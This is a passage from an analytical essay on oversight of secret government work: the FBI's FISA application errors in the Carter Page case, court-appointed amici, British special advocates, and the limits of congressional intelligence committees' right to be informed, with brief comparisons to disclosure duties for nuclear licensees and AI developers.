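Three people sign the form, but the later signers rely on the first. The supervisor reviews documents that the case agent chose, and the two often share a theory of the case. The auditors generally found no trace of the supervisor's review except the signature, so they could not tell how thorough it had been. Because these checks are far from independent, adding signatures does less to catch errors than it might seem.

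### The Carter Page applications

The FBI began investigating possible links between Donald Trump's presidential campaign and Russia in July 2016. From October 2016 to September 2017, it surveilled Carter Page under an initial order and three renewals. In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant inaccuracies and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces the first seven.

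Two of these were statements about Christopher Steele that the FBI's own evidence did not support. Steele's election research for the firm Fusion GPS was central to the application. The FBI told the court that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", which overstated its significance. It also said that he had not given information directly to the press. The FBI based this on his statement that he shared his research only with the FBI and his client, but a document in the Woods File showed that he had also given it to the State Department.

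The Woods Procedures could have caught both errors. Steele's handling agent later said he would not have approved the description of Steele's record, but nobody had asked him. The document about the State Department was already in the file.

In the other five, the FBI left something out:

- Page had been an approved "operational contact" for another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told it about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. Some of that information overlapped with facts in the application.
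- Steele had called one of his key sources a "boaster" who might embellish.
- George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser, had denied to an FBI informant that anyone in the campaign was working with Russia on the release of emails.
- Page had told an informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, for whom he was supposedly acting as an intermediary with Russia.
- The FBI quoted remarks by Page that fitted its theory but omitted his denials that he had met two Russians who featured in Steele's reports.

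An application with all five of these omissions could still have had a perfect Woods File, because every sentence left in the application could have had a supporting document. Even the database search for a target's past work as a source would not have revealed Page's relationship with the other agency, because it covers only work for the FBI.

The Inspector General attributed the problems mainly to the FBI team's failure to share what it knew with the lawyers in the Office of Intelligence, the step in the chain of reports where information passes from agent to lawyer. In *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, the court's presiding judge, Collyer (2019), noted that FBI personnel had given those lawyers false information and withheld material information that was "detrimental to the FBI's case". The lawyers did not hear about the seven problems before the last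 renewal, so all seven appeared in each of the three renewals. The Justice Department later told the court that the last two of the four applications did not have enough evidence for probable cause.

### Twenty-nine more applications

The Page investigation was unusually important politically, but the Inspector General later sampled 29 applications and found that the problems were more widespread. The 25 applications that had files averaged about 20 problems each, with fewer than five in one and about 65 in another. The auditors chose the sample by judgment, so this average may not hold for all of the FBI's applications.

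Agents' explanations resolved some of the problems, and the FBI's lawyers found further errors. The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors to the court. For another 209 statements (the match is a coincidence), the Woods File lacked proper support, but the FBI found it elsewhere. So the auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures across 29 applications.

The department sorted the 205 errors that it considered immaterial as follows:

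| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement differs from its source document | 93 | The application quoted a religious passage as the target's words, but the target had posted only the reference |
| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typographical error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document anywhere | 17 | Nothing showed that a source had heard something from the target's relative |
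| Wrong source named | 15 | The application credited social media for information that came from an informant |

Most of these errors are small, and a judge would probably not refuse an order over a contraction. The four errors that the department called material are more worrying. In one, the FBI told the court that the target supported a particular group, when the evidence showed support only for a cause. In another, it said the target was using a financial account as of a certain date, although some of the evidence for this was several years older.

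The number of reported material errors also rose as the review went on. The government reported one in June 2020 and another in July, when the FBI said in a press statement that there were only two. The FBI described the other errors, then numbering 201, as including misspelled words and slightly wrong dates, but the Inspector General pointed out that 124 of them were of other kinds. In October the government reported two more material errors in a letter that also answered questions from the court.

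The FBI then searched for the files themselves. In November 2020, while reporting to the court on how it was improving its accuracy, the FBI said it had accounted for all of its approximately 7,146 Woods Files. The auditors later found that at least 183 of them, about 2.6%, had been missing or incomplete when the search began. Field offices had rebuilt files, and the FBI counted these as "accounted for" without telling the court how many there were. The statement was literally true, but its selective framing gave the court little idea of how badly the FBI had kept its files.

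### The defense of the procedure

The FBI replied mainly that errors were a small proportion of the factual assertions. The first 14 applications in the sample contained about 2,651 assertions, and the FBI's review found errors in 64, or 2.4%. It considered only one of these errors material.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the applications were full of falsehoods, but it doesn't address the concern about omissions. The error rate was calculated only from the 2,651 assertions the FBI made, so it would have been just as low if agents had left out dozens of inconvenient facts.

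The reply also relies on the government's judgment of which errors matter. FBI field offices initially rejected 30 of the auditors' points that the Justice Department's lawyers later accepted as errors. One was a material omission that the field office had dismissed as "subjective". The auditors also read 34 reports of earlier internal reviews, in which reviewers had identified about 390 issues and judged none to be material.

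One field office complained that agents were putting their effort into "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of presenting accurate facts on the issues that matter. The Inspector General saw this complaint as a sign of carelessness, and worried that an office that dismisses small errors may also fail to report large ones. Both concerns are reasonable. In the Page case, a missing confirmation from a handling agent looked like a paperwork failure, but it let a serious overstatement through. On the other hand, an agent who has to find a document for every date has less time to search the case file for evidence that the target is innocent. If the FBI can do only one of these checks, the search for evidence of innocence is probably more useful to a court that hears one side.

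### What the court ordered

In December 2019, Collyer wrote that the FBI had violated its "heightened duty of candor" and gave the government until January 10, 2020 to explain how it would make its applications reliable. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, proposed twelve changes, including new training and forms that prompted agents to disclose unfavorable facts. Judge James Boasberg asked an outside lawyer, David Kris, to assess the plan as an *amicus*, or adviser to the court. Kris called the plan insufficient and wanted more reviews, more discipline for people who misrepresented facts, and a change in who signed the applications.

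Boasberg adopted some of this advice in March 2020. He barred FBI officials facing disciplinary proceedings from working on applications and required an attestation with every new application. Under the wording he endorsed, the case agent and the submitting lawyer declare that, to the best of their knowledge, the application fairly reflects all information that might call into question its facts or its case for probable cause.

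This attestation is aimed at omissions, which the Woods Procedures largely missed, and it makes a named person responsible for them. An agent who deliberately withholds a target's denials now has to sign a false statement. However, the agent attests only "to the best of their knowledge," so the attestation does nothing about facts in another agency's files or in parts of the case file the agent never read.

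After the first results from the 29 applications, Boasberg ordered the government to assess its errors and report to him regularly. In July 2021, the FBI moved responsibility for swearing to the facts from headquarters to agents in the field, which removed a link from the chain of reports. It also began keeping Woods Files electronically, but a larger computer system for preparing applications took much longer. In 2023, the FBI asked to stop its quarterly updates on the technology because they gave the court "little substantive information", but the court told it to continue until the system was in use.

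The most promising change came from the Justice Department, whose lawyers began "completeness reviews" in May 2020 to look for material information missing from applications. They also decided to stop telling the FBI in advance which applications they would pick for regular accuracy reviews. In the six months to February 2021, they reviewed 42 applications for completeness. The FBI had filed more than 7,000 applications in the roughly five years to March 2020, or about 680 every six months. If it kept filing at that rate, the completeness reviews covered about 6% of its applications.

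Under the deterrence condition, a 6% chance of review would deter a calculating agent only if the penalty were more than about 16 times the gain from leaving out a fact, even if every review found the omission. Few agents think like this, and most omissions are probably not deliberate. But the size of the penalty needed may explain why Kris put so much weight on discipline. The reviewers work in the same office as the lawyers who draft the applications, so they have better access to the evidence than the court does but less independence from the government.

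### Similar duties elsewhere

Other overseers have comparable rules. For nuclear plants, the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987, 10 CFR 50.9) requires information that a licensee gives to the Commission, or has to keep on file, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It also requires a licensee to report, within two working days, any information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security.

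A US securities rule forbids company officers and directors from misleading the company's auditors. In the European Union, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 101 covers fines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act prohibit certain false statements by developers of the most advanced models.

| Duty | What it requires | What triggers it | Penalty | Who could detect a breach |
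|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court, Rule 13 | Correct a misstatement or omission of material fact | The government discovers it | The rule names none | A reviewer who can read the case file |
| 10 CFR 50.9(a) | Give the regulator, and keep on file, complete and accurate information | Submitting information or keeping a required record | The section names none | An inspector who compares the record with the plant |
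| 10 CFR 50.9(b) | Report significant safety or security information within two working days | The licensee identifies it as significant | The section names none | An employee who knows what the managers concluded |
| US rule on misleading auditors | Make no materially false or misleading statement to the auditor, including by omission | Dealing with an auditor | Action by the securities regulator | An auditor with evidence from a bank or customer |
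| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Give the Commission the information it requests | A request | Fines, including for incomplete or misleading answers | An official with another source, such as tests of the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Make no false statement of the kinds each law covers | Making the statement | Civil penalties, which the state attorney general can seek | An employee or an outside evaluator |

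The first part of the nuclear rule covers records at the plant as well as reports to the regulator, so an inspector can find a breach without waiting for the company to send anything. The second part explicitly says that a licensee breaks it only by failing to report something it has already identified as significant. A company that never recognizes a hazard therefore does not break this part, and one that does recognize a hazard has an incentive not to write that down. The Commission has penalized false information, most famously in the case of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which a later section covers.

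A duty that begins with a request, as in the European law, helps only if officials know what to ask for. The two state laws ban false statements, but that ban does not by itself require a developer to mention a problem, so it depends on the laws' separate disclosure requirements to make the developer address the subject.

Larger penalties would strengthen most of these rules, but only against parties that expect someone to find the breach. For every duty in the table, finding a breach requires evidence beyond the overseen party's own report. The surveillance court's judges rarely have such evidence. The target could supply it most easily, but the government cannot tell the target about the case.

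## An advocate for the absent side

When the target of a secret proceeding cannot appear, the overseer can appoint an *adversarial advocate* to argue against the government, which is otherwise the only party present.

Such an advocate can contest the government's arguments and bring the judge facts that the government left out, two jobs that people often treat as one. Suppose the surveillance court had appointed an advocate in August 2006, when the NSA first asked to renew its telephone program. A capable lawyer could have argued that the law did not allow the agency to collect records about millions of people who were under no suspicion. But she would have read the same false description of the alert list as the judge, and would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

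### Why two partisans may find more than one neutral investigator

An overseer may get more evidence from two partisans than from a single neutral investigator, even though the single investigator seems cheaper and fairer. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why. A simple version of the argument follows.

An overseer must decide whether to expand a program, cut it back or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expanding it and, separately, evidence for cutting it. Searching for each kind takes $12,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one kind turns up, the overseer acts on it. If neither turns up, or both do and cancel out, she leaves the program alone. She cannot see how hard anyone searched, so she can base the searchers' pay only on her final decision.

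A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the program changes has a 40% chance of earning it if he makes one search. Making both searches raises that chance to only 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because he earns the bonus only if exactly one kind of evidence turns up, and the second search often cancels what he found in the first. The bonus must therefore be $150,000 to justify the second search, so he can expect to collect $72,000 for $24,000 of work.

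Two advocates, each paid only if her own side wins, cost much less than the neutral investigator. An advocate wins when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A $50,000 bonus therefore gives each an expected $12,000, just enough to cover her search, and the overseer gets both searches for an expected $24,000. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus, however large, would persuade the neutral investigator to make both.

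The neutral investigator also has a reason to hide evidence. If he finds evidence for both sides, he can still earn his bonus by suppressing the evidence for one of them. An advocate will suppress evidence too, but her opponent is looking for it.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) found that advocates can do better even than a neutral decision-maker who is, on average, just as well informed. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when nobody proves anything.

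Suppose a company is equally likely to be right or wrong. The company knows the truth 90% of the time, and its critic knows it 30% of the time. Each can prove what it knows but does so only when the proof helps its own case. If both stay silent, the judge should rule against the company, because a company in the right would usually have proved it. She then makes a mistake only when the company is right and has no proof, which is 5% of all cases. A judge who investigated alone and learned the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties, would guess in the other 40% and be wrong in 20% of all cases. If both parties knew the truth 60% of the time, a judge who relied on them would also be wrong in 20% of cases, so the whole gain in this example comes from knowing which party was more likely to have proof.

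Other economists are less sure that advocates are better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that hears the most favorable item of evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample, and found that neither method is always better. In the example of the plant with 20 test scores, one side could present the best score and the other the worst, and the judge could take the midpoint. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that midpoint is a better guide to the plant's typical score than the average of all 20. If most scores cluster in the middle and a few are extreme, the average is better, because each advocate will present an extreme score.

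### What secrecy does to the theory

These results mostly assume that both sides can find evidence, and secrecy breaks that assumption. In the example based on Dewatripont and Tirole, if the advocate for cutting the program has no access to the agency's records, the advocate for expanding it wins 40% of the time instead of 24%. The additional wins, 16% of all cases, are decisions in which an opponent with access could have found contrary evidence. In the example with 20 test scores, a judge who hears only from the plant sees the best score, about 0.95, but not the worst, about 0.05.

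Shin's burden of proof helps less than one might hope, even though the government is plainly the better-informed party. The company in the example either has conclusive proof or stays silent, but the government always submits an application full of supporting facts to the surveillance court, and the judge needs to know what else is in the file.

An advocate in a secret court therefore gets her evidence from the government, her opponent. She may still criticize the government's argument well, but the economic argument for using advocates to gather evidence applies to her only to the extent that she has access to it. Researchers have proposed a related contest between AI systems, which a later section covers.

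### The surveillance court's amici

For most of its history, the surveillance court had no one who regularly argued against the government. In 2015, after the Snowden disclosures, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which created a standing panel of outside lawyers and experts who can serve as *amici curiae*, or "friends of the court". The court must appoint one when a request raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint one in other cases. An amicus with the necessary security clearance can read the application and other material the court considers relevant.

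Neither rule does much about omissions. An application to surveil one person usually depends on facts, and leaving out awkward ones makes the case look more routine, so the applications that most need an opponent may be the least likely to get one. The court can share only what it has, which is mainly what the government filed. An amicus reading the first Carter Page application would have had no way to know about the denials the FBI left out.

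David Kris had more information when he assessed the FBI's reforms as an amicus in 2020, because the Inspector General's staff had already reviewed the FBI's records and published their findings.

Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center for Justice's liberty and national security program, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. She argued that Congress had worsened the problem in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which limits the issues that amici may address and favors former government personnel in their selection.

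The limit on issues is probably the more serious of her two complaints, because nobody can list an omission in advance. A former official may too readily share an agency's assumptions, but may also know which records it keeps and where its descriptions tend to go wrong. Kris criticized the FBI's plan even though he had once run the Justice Department's National Security Division.

Defenders of the 2024 act point to what amici have done since. Their best evidence concerns Section 702 of the surveillance law, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify broad categories of intelligence. The court approves the certifications and the procedures for handling the data, but not the individual targets. According to Goitein, there were 291,824 targets in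 2024. When Americans talk to those targets, the government collects their messages too.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* summarizes a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Amici now comment on every annual certification. In one case, the government wanted to search the collected data to vet people hoping to travel to the United States, and an amicus warned the court that this could expose the identities of Americans in the data. The NSA now generally shares information about an American in response to a vetting search only if doing so is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and the agency reasonably believes the information contains significant foreign intelligence.

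That summary expresses concern that the restriction goes too far, which at least suggests that the amicus made a real difference. But the risk was visible in the government's own proposal. The amicus did the job of contesting arguments by noticing something the court might have missed in a document the court already had.

The FBI's "filtering" tool shows how little an amicus can help when written procedures don't reveal what an agency is doing. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the tool let FBI staff search the collected data for Americans' communications without counting the searches, recording the reasons for them or getting the required approvals. The Volokh Conspiracy gives a more innocent explanation, that officials had not originally thought of narrowing a set of results as a separate search.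 Either way, an amicus who read the FBI's written procedures would have found rules for searches and no sign that the FBI wasn't applying them to some searches.

The tool also made the FBI's published record look better than it was. The figures for 2024 showed fewer searches for Americans' information and better compliance with the rules, but they left out every search agents made with the tool. An amicus who relied on those figures would have repeated the mistake.

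### Section 702 after June 2026

Congress has since let Section 702 lapse. The House voted 235 to 191 on April 29, 2026 to renew it until April 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 on June 5 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats in that vote. On June 11 the House failed to pass a short-term extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the authority expired the next day.

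The surveillance continued after the statute lapsed. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing from a privacy group, explains that the court had approved a new certification in March 2026, and that an active certification authorizes collection for its full term even if the statute lapses. This one runs until March 17, 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, although he worried that companies might start refusing to comply.

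By then Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was saying that Congress could renew the law in 2026 only by attaching it to a larger bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups wrote to congressional leaders to oppose this. The main changes that Banner and Backbone lists in the House bill are monthly reviews of FBI searches, criminal penalties for knowing violations and a requirement that FBI lawyers approve searches. None of these would give amici more access. If Congress does not renew the law by March, the amici will also lose the annual certification, the only occasion when they regularly take part.

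### Special advocates in Britain

British courts give the absent side's lawyer much more to read. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the government can ask a civil court for a *closed material procedure*, in which it relies on evidence that the other party and his own lawyers never see. A *special advocate*, a barrister with security clearance, reads the evidence and represents the excluded party's interests. She can argue that the government should disclose more of it, cross-examine witnesses in closed hearings and ask for further searches of official files.

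The advocate can speak freely with the person she represents only until she receives the secret material. After that, she needs permission, either from the court or through government staff who check what she wants to send. Suppose the secret evidence places a man at a meeting of extremists on a certain evening. He may have been at his sister's wedding, but the advocate cannot ask him where he was without revealing the allegation. If she doesn't know about the wedding, she can argue only that the evidence is weak.

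Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the system's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that it was broadly meeting its aims. Before 2013, a successful claim of secrecy meant that neither side could use the evidence, and the government sometimes had to settle lawsuits it might have won. Ouseley found no sign that officials were using the new procedure to hide information that was merely embarrassing.

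He also gave an example of secret evidence helping the excluded party. When the Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged the government in court, the judges would normally have presumed that officials had acted properly. The closed material rebutted that presumption, and the group won in the Court of Appeal. This is probably the best evidence that an advocate with access to the file can do more than criticize an argument, since the group could never have produced those facts itself.

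The special advocates had a much less favorable view of how the system worked in practice. Thirty-three of them signed a submission to the review, which UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduces, and between them they had experience of every case under the act. Ouseley's report for the Ministry of Justice sets out many of their complaints:

- They have the power to call witnesses but described it as "largely illusory". They had called experts in only one set of cases, and Ouseley knew of no ordinary witness who had given evidence for a claimant in a closed hearing.
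- Government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocates to propose which parts could be released. This delayed disclosure, so the advocates often had less to discuss with their clients while they could still speak freely.
- Replies to requests to communicate often came back after the deadline they concerned.
- Government lawyers routinely objected to their presence at settlement talks. All but one of the damages claims settled, so the claimants were deciding whether to accept an offer with only the government's view of the secret evidence.

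Ouseley agreed that the last practice could be unfair and recommended letting special advocates attend. He did not decide who was to blame for the delays, partly because the government complained in turn that the advocates made too many requests.

When the government applies for a closed procedure, it chooses which secret documents to show the judge. The advocates proposed that it provide a representative selection and indicate what it was holding back. Ouseley saw no need, because no court appeared to have felt misled at that stage. That is weak evidence by itself, since a court cannot feel misled by the absence of a document it never learns about. The evidence is more reassuring in Britain than it would be in the surveillance court, because in Britain a long disclosure process follows the application, and the special advocate can ask for more during it.

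The advocates' other main complaint was about money and staff, and Ouseley largely agreed. He made 20 recommendations, some urgent, and the government did not respond for a year and a half. In April 2024, UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports, 25 special advocates, most of those practicing in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. A colleague with more than 20 years in the role, who had stopped taking new cases the previous October, noted that special advocates' pay rates had not changed since 2001.

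The government published its response on May 29, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election, according to Rogerson (2024). The refusal may have prompted ministers to publish sooner, or they may just have been finishing outstanding work before the election. The dispute exposed a form of dependence that formal rules can fail to address. Special advocates argue independently of the government, but they rely on it for their offices, support staff and permission to write to the side they represent.

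### Access that would expose omissions

An advocate who reads only what the overseen party has filed can challenge the party's reasoning and sometimes catch a contradiction that points to a missing fact. She will seldom find an omission that leaves no trace in the filing. To find such omissions regularly, she needs rights to obtain information beyond the filing.

| Right | Omission it could expose | Main obstacle |
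|---|---|---|
| Read the whole case file | A target's denial that an agent recorded and left out | Each file takes a long time to read |
| Demand further searches | A record in another office or agency | The overseen party usually runs the search |
| Question the case agent or engineer | A doubt that nobody wrote down | The witness may not know the answer either |
| Appoint a technical expert | A system that works differently from its description | Few outside experts have clearance |
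| Consult the target, or use a summary he is allowed to see | An innocent explanation | The question may reveal the investigation |

The last of these is unavailable while a secret wiretap is running, but the other four can be done without telling the target anything. Reading the case file would probably help most in the surveillance court. The Justice Department already does this in its completeness reviews, but an amicus would be independent of the department.

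She wouldn't have to read every file. Suppose the court picked 10% of applications at random, without warning, and let amici examine them. At the FBI's earlier rate of filing, that would be about 68 files every six months. The department's reviews cover about 6%, so if the two selections were independent, the chance of at least one reviewer opening a given file would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.90), or about 15%. If every review found the omission, the penalty needed to deter a calculating agent would fall from about 16 times the gain to about six and a half times.

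Both reviewers would still be reading a file that the FBI put together. If an agent never wrote a fact down, or another agency held it, an amicus would have to question the agent or demand a search to find it.

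## The right of congressional intelligence committees to be informed

The Senate and House intelligence committees formally have most of the access to information that an amicus in the surveillance court lacks. They can request almost any document an intelligence agency holds, and the agencies must tell them about important activities without being asked.

Congress gave its intelligence committees the right to be informed after it learned from newspapers what the agencies had kept from it. In December 1974, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The following year the Senate opened an inquiry under Frank Church, and the House opened one under Otis Pike.

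Church negotiated with the Ford administration for access to files. According to the Senate, his committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, including the CIA's internal list of its questionable activities. Officials had written most of these documents for one another, so they wrote more frankly than they would have in a briefing. Pike fought the administration over what he could publish, and in January 1976 the House voted not to release his report without the President's clearance. Someone then leaked it to the press.

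The two permanent committees grew out of these inquiries.

### What the duty requires

In 1978, President Carter first ordered the agencies to keep the new committees "fully and currently informed." Congress put the requirement into law in its intelligence act for 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service. The duty covers significant activities that an agency is still planning, as well as illegal activities and significant failures.

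The law treats covert action, an operation abroad in which the United States hides its role, separately. The President must approve each one in a written "finding".

| Activity | Who must be told | When | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence work | Both committees | Currently, and in advance if significant | Agencies may take account of "exceptionally sensitive matters" |
| Covert action | Both committees | Before it begins | Same allowance for sensitive matters |
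| Covert action in "extraordinary circumstances" | Eight congressional leaders | Before it begins | The President must give written reasons and review the limit within 180 days |
| Covert action without advance notice | Both committees | "In a timely fashion" | The President must explain the delay |

The eight leaders, often called the Gang of Eight, are the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.

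Each qualification leaves the first judgment to the executive branch. President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986 and did not inform the committees before a Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings that November. Justice Department lawyers then advised that the word "timely" let the President decide almost entirely for himself when to inform them.

Limiting notice to a few leaders also restricts how they can use the information. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret NSA surveillance program. The briefing allowed the administration to say that it had informed Congress, but Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules prevented.

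A committee that suspects officials are withholding information can't do much in court. The law sets no penalty for officials who break the duty to inform and gives the committees no right to sue. A separate statute lets the Senate ask a judge to enforce its subpoenas, but not against executive officials who refuse by asserting a governmental privilege.

The committees' remaining remedies, such as cutting a budget or blocking a nominee, are political and usually require votes from members who don't know the secret. A 1974 law has more force because it bars spending on a covert action without a presidential finding.

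### Asking for something you don't know exists

A committee can request only what it has some reason to think exists. In 2002 the CIA videotaped interrogations of two detainees, and in November 2005 its officers destroyed the 92 tapes. A few congressional leaders heard about the tapes in 2003, but most committee members had a legal right to request them for three years without knowing they existed. The *New York Times* reported the destruction in December 2007.

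Even a member who knows roughly what to ask can get a narrow answer. The committees have no complete list of secret programs to check their briefings against, so they face the same difficulty as an overseer in Dye's model who cannot tell whether a silent party has evidence. A right to documents becomes much more useful once something outside the agency has shown the committees where to look.

### Six million pages

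The newspaper report on the tapes led to the most thorough test of the committees' right to information. The Senate committee's staff read CIA cables describing the taped interrogations and found that the interrogations were much harsher than the CIA had suggested in its briefings. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA's whole detention and interrogation program.

In a Senate speech in March 2014, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described how it got the documents. The CIA would not send them to the Senate, so committee staff had to read them in a building the CIA had leased in Virginia, on a computer network the CIA had set up with a section reserved for the committee. Contractors working for the CIA read every document before releasing it, which was slow and cost tens of millions of dollars.

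The committee eventually received more than 6.2 million pages, without an index or any clear order. A person reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 52 years to finish. The staff asked for a search tool, and the CIA provided one.

The CIA kept some control over the collection throughout. It held back about 9,400 documents because the White House might claim executive privilege over them, and the committee never received them. In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already seen were gone. CIA personnel had removed about 920 documents or pages from the committee's side of the network. According to Feinstein, the CIA first denied this, then blamed its contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied.

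### The Panetta review

In 2010 the search tool also found drafts of an internal CIA review. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, had ordered the review to track the contents of the documents going to the committee. Feinstein said she did not know whether the CIA had provided the drafts deliberately or by mistake, or whether a whistleblower had provided them.

Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing and supported findings that the CIA later disputed in its official response. The CIA said the drafts were unfinished, privileged and never meant for the committee. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the agency could keep them secret, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they matched the Senate study. If Feinstein was right, the committee had accidentally found the CIA's frank assessment of itself, which an overseer would especially want to see.

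Committee staff took printed portions of the review to a safe in the Senate. The CIA considered this a breach of its arrangement with the committee. Feinstein replied that the agency had already destroyed tapes and removed documents, so the committee needed to keep its own copy.

In January 2014, CIA personnel searched the committee's section of the network to find out how its staff had obtained the review. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, publicly dismissed accusations of hacking. That July, the CIA's Inspector General found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly gained access to the committee's files or caused others to do so. The Inspector General also found that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to investigate the committee's staff for possible crimes.

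Brennan apologized, but nobody was prosecuted. A review board that the CIA convened recommended no discipline, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network. This ambiguity would have mattered much less if the committee had kept the documents on its own computers, since an agency that stores its overseer's evidence can see which records interest the overseer most.

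### What the study found, and the replies

The committee approved the full study in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages two years later. The committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

Most importantly, the study tested the CIA's claim that harsh interrogation had produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise. The staff traced the 20 examples the CIA had cited most often through the agency's own cables and concluded that all 20 were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the detainee had given the information before the harsh treatment began, or the CIA already had it from another source.

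The study also found that the CIA had held at least 119 detainees, although the agency had consistently said there were fewer than 100. The CIA first told the committee's leaders about the interrogation techniques in September 2002, after it had used them, the study found. The other members learned of them in September 2006, on the day President Bush told the public.

In its 2013 response, the CIA accepted that it had managed the program badly at first and that some of its statements had been inaccurate, but it denied any systematic effort to mislead. It also argued that nobody can know whether the same intelligence would have emerged without the techniques.

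Six Republican members of the committee, in their minority views, argued that the program had produced valuable intelligence and that the CIA had not impeded congressional oversight. They also criticized the staff for interviewing nobody who took part in the program. A Justice Department criminal investigation had made interviews difficult, so the staff relied on documents and records of earlier interviews. Republicans had withdrawn from the study in 2009 partly because of this difficulty.

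The lack of interviews seriously weakens any judgment about motive, because a cable can show that a briefing was wrong but rarely that the briefer knew it. The minority's objection has less force against the comparison of the agency's statements with its records, which does not depend on what the speakers believed. A committee that had received only briefings and testimony could not have made that comparison.

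It came very late, though. President Obama had ended the program in January 2009, almost four years before the committee approved the study.

### Knowing and not being able to say

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked Director of National Intelligence James Clapper whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly."

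The NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, under the same program whose alert list the surveillance court had reviewed in 2009. Wyden and some of his colleagues knew this from classified briefings. Wyden had sent Clapper's office the question the day before, and afterward his staff asked the office to correct the answer, but it did not do so publicly. The public learned of the program that June from Snowden's disclosures. Clapper then gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. He first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, and later apologized for a "clearly erroneous" answer, saying he had not been thinking of the telephone program.

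Wyden had the information but could not use it. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a senator who reveals secrets risks losing his committee seat and his access. The Senate committee can vote to release classified information, and if the President objects, the full Senate decides. A senator trying to build the majority this requires can't freely explain to colleagues outside the committee why the information matters.

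The committees themselves can also keep information from other members of Congress. In 2011, before a vote to renew the law behind the telephone program, the Obama administration sent both committees a written description of the program for other members to read. The House committee did not pass it on, so many representatives voted without having seen it. The executive branch could accurately say that it had provided the information.

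### Do agencies withhold, or does Congress not ask?

Scholars of intelligence oversight attribute its failures mainly to the executive branch withholding information or to lawmakers taking too little interest. Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, emphasizes how much lawmakers depend on the executive branch's willingness to inform them. He has also criticized members for taking an interest only after a scandal, but in his account even a diligent overseer can learn little from an agency that stonewalls.

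Amy Zegart, another political scientist, puts more of the blame on Congress. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), she argues that members have little electoral reason to become experts on intelligence, because few voters care about it and members can't tell them about secret work done well. Congress also weakens its own committees by splitting control of intelligence budgets and, for much of their history, by limiting how long members could serve. The Senate abolished its eight-year limit in 2004, after the commission on the September 11 attacks called for more experienced overseers.

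The two explanations suggest different reforms. If agencies withhold, Congress needs stronger rights to documents. If members don't ask, those rights will go unused.

The interrogation program fits Johnson's explanation better, because Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, asked for more information and did not get it. The vote to invade Iraq fits Zegart's explanation. Senators could read a 92-page classified assessment of Iraq's weapons before voting in October 2002, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six had read past its short summary. The assessment was badly wrong, but it contained dissents and doubts that the summary played down.

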